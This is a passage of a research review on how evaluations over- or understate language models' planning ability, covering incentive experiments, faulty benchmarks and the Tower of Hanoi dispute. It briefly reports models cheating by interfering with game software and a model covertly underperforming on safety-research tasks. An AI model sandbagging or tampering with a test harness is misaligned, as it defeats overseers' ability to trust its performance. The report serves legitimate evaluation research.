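A model that uses all the ability it showed in the subtasks scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

For example, with five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. An agent that measures each block once and takes the two highest readings gets about 17.2 cm. If it could have found every height exactly, its score would be (17.2 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or about 0.88. Careful measuring therefore improves the result fairly little in this task, and a small shortfall in the score can reflect a large difference in how much work the agent did.

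Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls in the tasks that required measuring were too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them.

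The models did better on a task closer to planning. Given the block heights, they had to divide the blocks between two towers as equal in height as possible, which required only generating arrangements, comparing them and picking the best. Several models used their full ability, but Everitt and colleagues had to add a nudge before all the models reliably recognised that their first arrangement might not be the best. Without the nudge, a test would probably have underestimated how well some models could search.

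A model could also score low because it doesn't see how better measurements lead to a taller tower. Such a model has failed to plan, and has no hidden planning ability for an incentive to bring out. But Everitt and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, so unused ability better explains most of the shortfall. They could not test reasoning models systematically, because these often invented the environment's replies. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the shortfall may differ in current agents.

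### Stakes stated in the prompt

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change how hard a model worked by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The model built taller towers when encouraged and shorter ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. They report that even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed. But the same model got a nearly full score in the main experiment, so it is unclear how much ability was left unused.

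Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, compared encouraging models to try harder with offering them a prize. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the prompts.

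| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Prize the model had ranked high, against one it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urgent appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Model described as "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The result for preferred prizes is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, the share that would mean the difference had no effect. The models therefore wrote better when told to, but not when a better text would bring about an outcome they had chosen. Length may explain some of the appeal's effect, because the appeal made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts.

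Offers of money have also had little effect. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudoku puzzles. Promising the models money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. On four of the tasks, the models already averaged at least 90% accuracy, so they had little room to improve. They had much more room on the sudokus, which require thinking several steps ahead and of which they solved only 25%. But the researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and counted longer answers as wrong. A model that responded to the money by reasoning for longer might have exceeded this limit, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning models that can write as much as they need.

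Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that it was easier to worsen models' performance than to improve it. They added short statements before a wide range of tasks given to five older models, including GPT-4o. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference reliably led to shorter and worse answers. Promises of $1,000, threats of punishment and words of encouragement had mixed effects that varied by model. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it for every model except Llama 3.1. Some statements changed the models' reported motivation, or their choice between two tasks, more than their performance on the task.

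Scores can also depend on the purpose a prompt gives for a task. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed less of the same kind of coding work when the prompt presented the work as safety research (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

None of these experiments measured planning directly, so they show only how much a model's performance changes with the stated stakes. Promised rewards have little effect on performance, but instructions about how to work can have a large one, as "take a step back" prompting did in the two-step task. An instruction to try harder or reason first adds to what the model has to do, while a promise of money doesn't change the task, and the money is never paid.

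### Whether models respond to points

Points differ from promised money because they are part of the task and the agent can work out how its actions affect them. Gerson and Aditya tested whether models weigh points in this way by having them play chess and six-by-six tic-tac-toe against strong programs. In tic-tac-toe, the agent earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could give up points for a hint that showed the best move, and the researchers varied how many points a hint required. It could also cheat by interfering with the game's software, without losing any points for doing so.

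As the number of points deducted for a hint increased, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro gradually took fewer hints and cheated more often in both games. When each hint deducted 11 points, a win after one hint left a total of −1, the same as a loss without hints, and these three models almost never took a hint. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, still took hints often.

There were only 20 runs at each hint penalty, so any single percentage is imprecise, but the same trend appeared in three models and two games. The stronger models were not trying only to maximise their points, because cheating lost no points and an agent with that goal would never have given any up for a hint. Something in these models' training seems to have made them reluctant to cheat, and the points they would lose by taking a hint weighed against that reluctance.

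These results make it plausible that capable models would also plan more when planning earned more points. However, the models were told the penalty for a hint, whereas in the two-step task they are not told how much planning would raise their score. To respond to that benefit, an agent would have to estimate it from the rules or from its results so far. Working out from the rules that planning raises its score is itself planning, so a model that never starts to plan might never discover the benefit.

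### How often an agent should plan

For an agent that acts many times in a row, the choice is not simply between planning and not planning. It can make a plan, follow it for a while and replace it when it stops being useful. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe when this is worthwhile. An agent should make a new plan if:

expected reward with the new plan − expected reward with the old plan > cost of planning

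Replanning uses tokens, can cause delay, and does harm when an agent changes plans too often. The agent may walk halfway to one goal, turn towards another and then turn back, and poor plans make this worse. How much a new plan helps depends on the age and type of the old one. A general plan, such as controlling the centre of a chessboard, stays useful for many moves but gives little guidance. An exact sequence of moves gives more guidance but may be useless as soon as the opponent does something unexpected.

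Paglieri and colleagues varied how often Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, wrote a plan. They instructed it to plan before every action, at longer intervals such as every second, fourth or eighth action, or never. The model searched for routes through networks it could see only a small part of, and played Crafter, a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft. In both environments, it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

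The experiment did not penalize the model for using tokens, so planning too often worsened its results for another reason, most likely the instability. An evaluator who compared only constant planning with no planning would therefore underestimate how much planning can help. The model could also have looked ahead before choosing even when it wrote no plan.

### Misjudging how much reasoning a task needs

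An agent with a limited reasoning budget also has to decide where to use it. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether models can do this in advance. They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on sets of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. They first measured whether each model could solve each problem and how many tokens it used. They then gave the model a budget of half the total and had it choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to assign to each.

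The researchers scored these lists using their earlier measurements. A score of 0 matches attempting the problems in random order, and 1 matches the best possible choice by someone who knows in advance which problems the model can solve and how many tokens each one takes. The average score was 0.10 when each problem used as many tokens as it had in the earlier measurements, regardless of how many the model had assigned. The average fell to −0.60 when a problem counted only if the model had assigned enough tokens to it.

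The random order that the models were compared with did not have to assign any tokens, so the negative score doesn't mean that the models did worse than chance under the same rules. Dividing the budget equally among the problems that a model had chosen gives clearer evidence of poor judgement. An equal split uses no information about the problems, yet it did better than the models' own assignments, closing 57% of the gap between the two average scores. Extended reasoning helped models solve more problems but did not consistently improve how they divided the budget.

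A model may therefore reason too little about a move because it misjudges how much reasoning the move needs. Raising the reward for planning would not necessarily correct this. The result may not fully apply to agents, because Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's models had to commit themselves before starting any problem, while an agent in a game can usually keep reasoning until it finds a good move.

### How training can encourage or suppress planning

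*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains how training with rewards can produce reasoning before acting, even though the reasoning itself earns no reward. Its mathematical model adds "thought actions" to a Markov decision process. A thought action changes the agent's internal state but has no effect on the world and brings no reward. It also uses up a step, and in the paper's example each step of delay makes a later reward worth 10% less.

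The example is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states, and at the start of training it always walks left in one and right in the other. In the left-walking state it will never reach the reward by walking, so it benefits from switching states, even though the extra step reduces the reward's value to 90%. After one round of training, the agent had learned to switch and then walk right. After four rounds, it walked right immediately when it was near the reward and switched first only when it was further away. After ten, it never switched, because it had learned to walk right in both states.

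Training favours thinking only if it leads the agent to better actions than it would otherwise take. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible agent in their mathematical model never thinks, because it already acts well and thinking would only delay it. No language model acts this well on every task, but the example suggests how planning could become hidden. If a model were trained mostly on problems it could solve immediately, it might learn to answer without reasoning, even on new problems where reasoning would help.

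The agent in this example only switches from one habit to another and doesn't predict consequences, so its thinking is not planning in the full sense. Rewards could therefore also teach a model to write reasoning that helps it without teaching it to plan.

Developers can also penalize reasoning directly. Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, using the task reward minus a penalty for the tokens in each plan. If a similar agent were trained on the original two-step task with a penalty equivalent to 0.01 treasures per plan, training would push it to stop planning, because Kool and colleagues estimate that full planning gains only 0.002 treasures per trial. A penalty of 0.01 points would hardly matter in the redesigned task, where planning earns far more.

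Planning was worthwhile in Crafter. Paglieri and colleagues first had their agent imitate a larger model that planned at varying intervals, then trained it with rewards. It learned from less experience than an agent trained the same way without plans, and it reached difficult goals more consistently. With plans written by people, the trained agent did even better and could collect diamonds, the hardest goal in the game. It could evidently follow better plans than it wrote, so its results without human plans understated its ability to follow plans, though not its ability to make them.

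Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained commercial models to limit the length of their answers and finish tasks promptly. They compare this to the way people and animals save energy while pursuing a goal. In this comparison, a model's incentive to save effort comes from its training, where an evaluator cannot see it. Two models with the same ability to plan could then plan different amounts on a test because one developer penalized token use more heavily during training.

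### Which weak incentives could hide planning

Rewards during training are the most likely of the three kinds of incentive to hide planning. A habit of answering briefly, learned in training, can persist in a test where longer reasoning would earn more points, and the points on offer may do little to change it. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments took two copies of a model, trained only one to be brief and then compared their planning.

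Money and preferred prizes made little difference, so leaving a promised reward out of the prompt is unlikely to hide much planning. A prompt can still hide planning if it tells the model that the result doesn't matter, requires an immediate answer, or doesn't mention that the first idea may not be the best.

When planning adds few points, a model's score can fail to show that it plans. But a model that answers immediately has no reason to plan less in that case, because planning less saves it no computation. A reasoning model might well write less when the task makes clear that planning adds almost no points. Held and colleagues varied how many points planning could add within a single task. Researchers could repeat their experiment with a reasoning model and check whether it writes more tokens before each choice when planning adds more points.

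## What larger agent benchmarks reward, and what agents do when planning pays

A planner in the two-step task looks only one move ahead. In larger benchmarks, language models arrange trips, restack blocks or solve puzzles that take dozens of moves. A careless early choice often makes the goal harder to reach, so planning should help. A low score can still understate a model's planning ability if the answer key is wrong, the model has no room to reason, or the task also requires skills largely unrelated to planning.

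### Faulty answer keys

Natural Plan is a Google benchmark of everyday planning problems. Models have to find a meeting time that suits several calendars, fit in visits to friends in different places, or order the cities of a trip so that direct flights connect them. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, noticed that models did well on calendars but badly on trips, and inspected the problems by hand. Some calendar problems had several correct times, but the answer key listed only one. For trips, the key counted a day of travel as a day in both cities, so three days in Rome and four in Paris take six days. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini lost marks because they counted that day only for the departure city, which makes seven days.

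On the trip problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. The answer key is evidently consistent enough that a model can score almost perfectly if it counts days the same way. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal language and pass it to a conventional planning program, which searched for the route. The score stayed low, at 3.3%. The program should have helped if GPT-5.4 was bad at searching for routes, so the model more likely misread the problems or counted days differently from the key.

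The marking adds further noise to the scores. GPT-5-mini marked each plan by comparing it with the key. When it marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for one task varied by 12 percentage points, and the average variation over seven tasks was 6.8 points. Small differences between models on these tests are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Answers without written reasoning

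Some tests require a model to answer at once, as GPT-3 did in the two-step task. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can plan under this restriction. They used star-shaped networks, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a centre. The prompt lists the connections and identifies the centre and the far end of one branch. The model has to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections, most simply by working back from the far end.

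With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 beat random guessing on branches up to five connections long, or up to seven when the prompt included solved examples. This standard is lenient, since a model can beat guessing and still be wrong most of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on final answers alone, reached five connections. Models trained instead to write out the path back from the far end solved problems with twenty connections after only 20 training updates.

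A test that allows no writing can therefore show a limit that disappears when models are allowed to write. However, the training showed the models exactly what to write, so they might not have found the method unaided. Tracing a branch backwards also involves no choices, because each point has only one connection leading back, so these networks test how many steps a model can string together rather than how well it compares alternatives.

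All-or-nothing marking also hid some ability. When Xu and colleagues tested one of their trained models, Qwen 2.5-7B, on longer branches, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch, but not the first point. It had apparently traced the branch part of the way back, but received no credit for this.

### Whole plans and single actions

The evidence mostly contradicts the idea that benchmarks understate planning when they ask for whole plans. That idea is plausible because a model that has to submit a whole plan can't see what each action did, while an agent that acts one step at a time can.

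*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared writing a whole plan with acting one step at a time on 50 tasks, such as moving parcels between cities and assigning patients to hospital beds. A program checked every action against a hidden formal description of the task. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all older models without extended reasoning. GPT-4o did best at writing whole plans, solving 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks after reasoning step by step. No model solved more than 40% when acting one step at a time.

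The agents could have avoided this gap. The researchers prove that an agent in their environment can always read the full task, work out a whole plan as before, and then carry it out one action at a time. The step limit left enough room for every whole plan that had succeeded. Instead, the agents began acting before they had a complete plan, and they looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. About two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks failed because they tried an impossible action, which ended the attempt under the rules. The step-by-step format therefore understated how well the same models could plan.

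Letting agents retry after mistakes narrows the gap. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld problems. It solved 65 by writing whole plans, retrying when a plan failed, and 68 by moving one block at a time in a resettable simulator. A difference of three problems in a single run is too small to show that either method solves more, and the step-by-step method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. When working step by step, the model also gave up on six problems it declared unsolvable, although it had solved four of them by writing whole plans.

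An agent has to decide when to look, when to reset and when to give up, but making these decisions is different from working out the consequences of actions. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that such auxiliary demands hold back smaller language models more than larger ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A dispute that began in June 2025 involved several of these problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only the top disk on a peg may move, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks.

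The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of them could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit method for solving the puzzles did not prevent the failures. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

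Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. One objection concerned the length of the answers. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. At about ten tokens per move, the lists grow as follows:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
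|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

From 13 disks on, a correct answer does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so failures there can't be used to judge planning. But most models collapsed before nine disks, when a correct answer still took only a small part of the limit. Lawsen conceded this in a corrected version and suggested that the models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short. A model that stops for this reason may have been able to give the rest of the plan. It is unclear how many failures this explains, since Shojaee and colleagues found that models often settled on a wrong answer early in their reasoning and never recovered.

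Occasional errors could also produce a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects an error. Its chance of listing every move correctly is 53% with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. A graph of these figures would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally reliable on each move at every size.

The second objection is decisive for the items it concerns. In the river puzzle, each of several actors has an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which later re-examined the river puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen went further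 and wrote that models scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but he quoted no such answers. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. They evidently knew the method, but the puzzle is a common example in programming courses, so they may have recalled the program instead of working it out.

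Neither side's result is strong evidence about planning. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi without looking ahead, by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. A model can succeed by following this rule or fail by losing its place in it. Lawsen similarly argues that a long solution does not make a puzzle hard, because each move in this one is easy to determine.

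Lawsen credited Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing in the reply and later called the paper a joke full of errors, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. Whatever he intended, anyone can check the reply's two main objections, which concern the number of moves and the impossible river crossings.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, then removed the need for long answers by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time. A tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. Their accuracy still collapsed at fewer disks than when they gave the whole solution at once, and they often looped. With eight disks, they returned to an earlier position and repeated what they had done there about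 40% of the time.

This is good evidence that output limits were not the only problem, but Su and colleagues ran each size only once per model. Only versions without extended reasoning used the tool, so the experiment does not explain why reasoning models collapsed. They also suggest that a model can recall a complete solution more easily than it can resume one in the middle, which would mean that the whole-answer format overstated the models' ability.

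La Malfa and colleagues later gave GPT-5-mini Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, and it solved 73% of them without a planning program, so the collapse was not a permanent limit either.

### A puzzle with no obvious next move

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, chose the 8-puzzle, in which looking ahead matters more. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No solvable position needs more than 31 moves. But a player who always makes the move that seems to bring the tiles closer to their places can get stuck, because tiles often have to move out of place temporarily to let others through.

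The researchers gave four models the same 50 random puzzles and did not let them run code. GPT-5-Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, did best, solving 30% when the prompt demonstrated a search method but only about 8% when the prompt just stated the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one of three prompts, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. These two failed mostly by making impossible moves, which suggests that they had lost track of the board. Such errors can make a model with a sound approach look like a poor planner.

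Models that failed could try up to three more times, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when the researchers also told it what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average, and 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Two other models improved as much from the extra attempts alone as with any feedback, so keeping their earlier progress may account for much of the gain.

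In a final experiment, the researchers gave each model a list of all the valid moves, asked for the best one, applied it and asked again. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the run. GPT-5-mini usually kept going until it reached the limit of 50 moves. On average it made about 47 moves, which brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places.

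Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning, because the models no longer had to work out which moves were valid. But the new format also removed the record of positions a model had already visited. The prompt still showed its previous move, but that wasn't enough to help it avoid longer loops. A model that worked out a full solution before every move would not have needed the record. GPT-5-Thinking could do this for some of the puzzles, as its whole answers show, so it probably searched less when the prompt asked for only one move. Everitt and colleagues similarly found that models measured blocks less carefully when the measuring was part of a larger task.

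The 0% therefore understates GPT-5-Thinking's ability, but 30% is also low for puzzles with short solutions and generous token limits. The model could look ahead in this puzzle, but not reliably.

### Deep lines and shallow choices

Scores and moves don't show how a model reached its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied the models' written reasoning. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one has four in a line. Fourteen of the models gave access to their complete reasoning. For each of the 9,696 turns these models played, GPT-5 converted the reasoning into a tree of the moves the model had considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on.

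The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, and no model averaged more than 3.5. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated four to six, although it inferred this from the moves they chose rather than from anything they wrote. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference, though with only 14 models they could have missed a modest benefit.

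The researchers then tested which parts of the trees best predicted the move that a model made. Let h be a score for a position, based on the lines that each player could still complete and on how central the pieces are. A short-sighted player values a move by the h of the position right after it. A player who uses the whole tree carries values back from the end of each line, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them. A third formula blends the two:

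value of a position = (1 − γ) × h + γ × value after the best next move

"Best" means best for whoever moves next. At γ = 0, the formula scores a move only by the h of the position it leads to, and at γ = 1 it relies entirely on the lines of play written in the model's reasoning. Suppose move A leads to a position with an h of 5, but the model's reasoning includes a reply that lowers it to −3. Move B leads to a position with an h of 3, and the best reply lowers it to 2. A player with γ = 0 chooses A, and a player with γ = 1 chooses B.

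For all 13 models with enough data, the short-sighted formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula, and the estimate of γ was close to zero. On turns where only one of the two formulas predicted the actual move, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. The models wrote out longer lines of moves but didn't seem to use them when choosing.

A "short-sighted" player who relies on the score h will still avoid leaving three enemy pieces with an open fourth square, because h includes the opponent's threats. Models that gave such threats more weight won more games. Choosing moves by h counts as planning one move ahead, because the choice depends on the position each move leads to.

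Chen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning caused the move by deleting parts of the reasoning and having three models choose a move again based on the remaining text. The table shows how often the move changed, as a range across the three models.

| Text deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the largest rejected option | 0.0–1.2% |
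| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about later moves put back too | 2.1–3.7% |

The reasoning affects the choice, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed it. Once the paragraphs about the move itself were restored, restoring those about later moves had almost no further effect. However, a paragraph about the immediate consequences may contain a conclusion, such as "this move is safe", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Restoring that paragraph would bring back the result of the deeper search without the search. A stricter test would change a later move in the reasoning so that a good line becomes a losing one, and check whether the model chooses a different move.

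Even with this doubt, both methods indicate that deep lines have little influence. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because models predict distant positions poorly, in which case ignoring them is sensible. Giving a model an accurate picture of the board after each move it considers would test this. Whatever the reason, the length of the lines a model writes is a poor measure of how far ahead it plans.

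### Abilities that don't reach the answer

Yan and colleagues argue that models can plan further ahead than they appear to, and attribute short-sighted behaviour to a distortion at the start of an answer. In their account, a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text the model produces, so the model is less certain which continuation fits the prompt and falls back on what was common in its training. As its own text accumulates, it becomes more certain and shifts towards the plan that fits the prompt. Because of this shift, the model's early internal activity predicts its later words poorly, which makes it look as if it had no plan.

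The experiment with random sequences had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, list made-up heights of people. Late in the list, Llama's internal activity explained nearly 80% of the variation in numbers a few places ahead, and Qwen's explained almost all of it. However, the models always chose the most likely next word, which can make lists repetitive, and a repetitive list is easy to predict whether or not the model plans it.

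In the second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 random numbers. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued a list of its own numbers, its first number averaged 9.4, as the theory predicts. But Llama's first numbers differed significantly between the two kinds of list for only five of the seven true averages. In two of those five cases, its first number was further from the true average when it continued its own list. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

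The theory also fits poorly with the puzzle results. In four-in-a-row, models wrote a lot of their own text before choosing a move but still made little use of the deeper lines of play. In the Tower of Hanoi, agents fell into loops as the record of their own moves grew. Distortion at the start of an answer may add to such failures, but it can't explain these two. Having a model restate a puzzle in its own words before moving could test whether the theory applies to planning.

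*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of hidden knowledge. The researchers asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters whether possible answers to planning questions were valid. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to make the same judgement. The probe was right 66% of the time and the models only 50%. The networks evidently contained some information about which answers were valid that did not reach their output. This doesn't show that the models could have used that information, because the researchers trained the probe on correct answers and gave the models no such help.

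The same researchers found that "planning" may cover two separate abilities. They analysed results on 1,040 questions of eight kinds, such as which actions are possible now, what an action changes, and which facts can never become true. A formula with two abilities fitted the results best:

chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the first demand × chance of meeting the second

A model with a 90% chance of meeting one demand and a 20% chance of meeting the other would thus answer correctly only 18% of the time. The first ability, reasoning about single actions and their effects, improved with larger models and written reasoning, but the second, working out what is reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through, hardly improved with either. A benchmark made up mostly of questions about single actions could therefore show steady progress even if models got no better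 at the second. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, where the pattern may differ.

### Where newer models stand

Planning tests from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. CogEval, by Momennejad and others, tested whether eight models, including GPT-4, could find routes through small networks described in words. The models often invented connections or went in loops. In another early test, models' success in Blocksworld fell to almost zero when researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, which suggested that the models were recalling familiar solutions.

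PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems, includes such a disguised version, called Mystery Blocksworld. The table gives results from La Malfa and colleagues, who have updated their 2025 paper with newer models. Each result is an average over three runs of 50 problems.

| Type of problem | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planning program | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
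| Logistics (delivering parcels) | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash solves almost all of the benchmark without help, and disguising the names makes no difference. This is strong evidence against the older view that language models can only repeat familiar plans, although the disguised problems have been public for years and may be in the model's training data.

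GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret. It solved nearly everything with the planning program, so it could describe the problems formally, but without the program it often failed to produce the right sequence of actions. GPT-5.4 can run with its reasoning switched off, as it did in the star-shaped networks, so part of the gap between it and Gemini might come from a difference in how much reasoning each model did. Running both at several reasoning budgets would show whether it does.

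Testing a model only with a planning program can also lead an evaluator to underestimate what the model can do alone. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes to marked squares in a warehouse. On versions with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone but only 20% when it had to describe the puzzle for a planning program.

### Success on long tasks

A long solution does not necessarily require much lookahead. A corridor in Sokoban adds many moves but few real choices, so the difficulty is largely in keeping count. Long plans in Blocksworld can also require little lookahead. In tests by Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote some plans of more than a hundred actions. On most levels of difficulty, its plans were shorter on average than those of a conventional planning program that had three minutes to improve its solution. The researchers take this as a sign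 that the model recalled solutions from its training. A simple method would also explain the result, since fast procedures can find nearly the shortest plan in Blocksworld without searching through alternatives.

In long real-world tasks, unlike these puzzles, agents get useful feedback along the way. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Göbel and colleagues use this difference to explain why agents do well at programming while their own agent gained little from acting step by step. Their simulator reported each new arrangement of blocks but not whether the agent was closer to the goal. An agent with good feedback can finish a long task by looking one or two steps ahead and correcting its mistakes.

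Success on a long task shows that an agent can keep to a goal and avoid or repair most errors. If at each step it had a 1% chance of making an error it could not repair, it would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. An agent that regularly completes such tasks must be more reliable than that, whether it foresees problems or notices them afterwards.

Tasks with irreversible mistakes better distinguish foreseeing mistakes from repairing them, because noticing a mistake afterwards is too late. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents on such tasks, and most failed by taking an action that checking the current state would have ruled out. Nobody has yet run the newest reasoning models on those tasks. Doing so could show whether these models foresee such mistakes or have only become better at repairing them.

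## How to check that a task measures planning

A task can have irreversible mistakes without testing planning. An agent might avoid them all by following a simple rule, such as checking the current state before each action. The table lists seven checks for an evaluator to make before trusting a result. The first four need little compute because they don't involve a language model.

| Check | Change the test if |
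|---|---|
| State the ability | two readers could disagree about which choices show it |
| Run agents with known strategies | an agent that never plans scores as well as the planner |
| Compare the payoff to planning with chance | the planner often loses in a test of the intended length |
| Analyse simulated choices | the analysis confuses planners with other agents |
| Test knowledge of the rules | the model can't say where single actions lead |
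| Vary the payoff to planning | something else that affects choices varies with it |
| Tell the model to plan | the instruction also gives away the method |

### Stating the ability

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The definition of planning can be disputed too. Some researchers would say a model is planning if it chooses a move based on the position right after it, as models mostly did in four-in-a-row, while others would require it to compare longer sequences of moves.

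A testable claim could be that a model, given a list of flight connections, can choose the first flight of a five-flight route to the planet with the higher payoff. This claim covers only combining known connections, so failing to discover connections or to recover from a missed flight should not count against the model.

Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing each part of a composite ability and any unrelated demands, such as the format of the answer. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a particular format, which can be hard for a model to produce. Allowing retries helps to distinguish a model that can't plan from one that makes formatting errors, such as misplacing a bracket.

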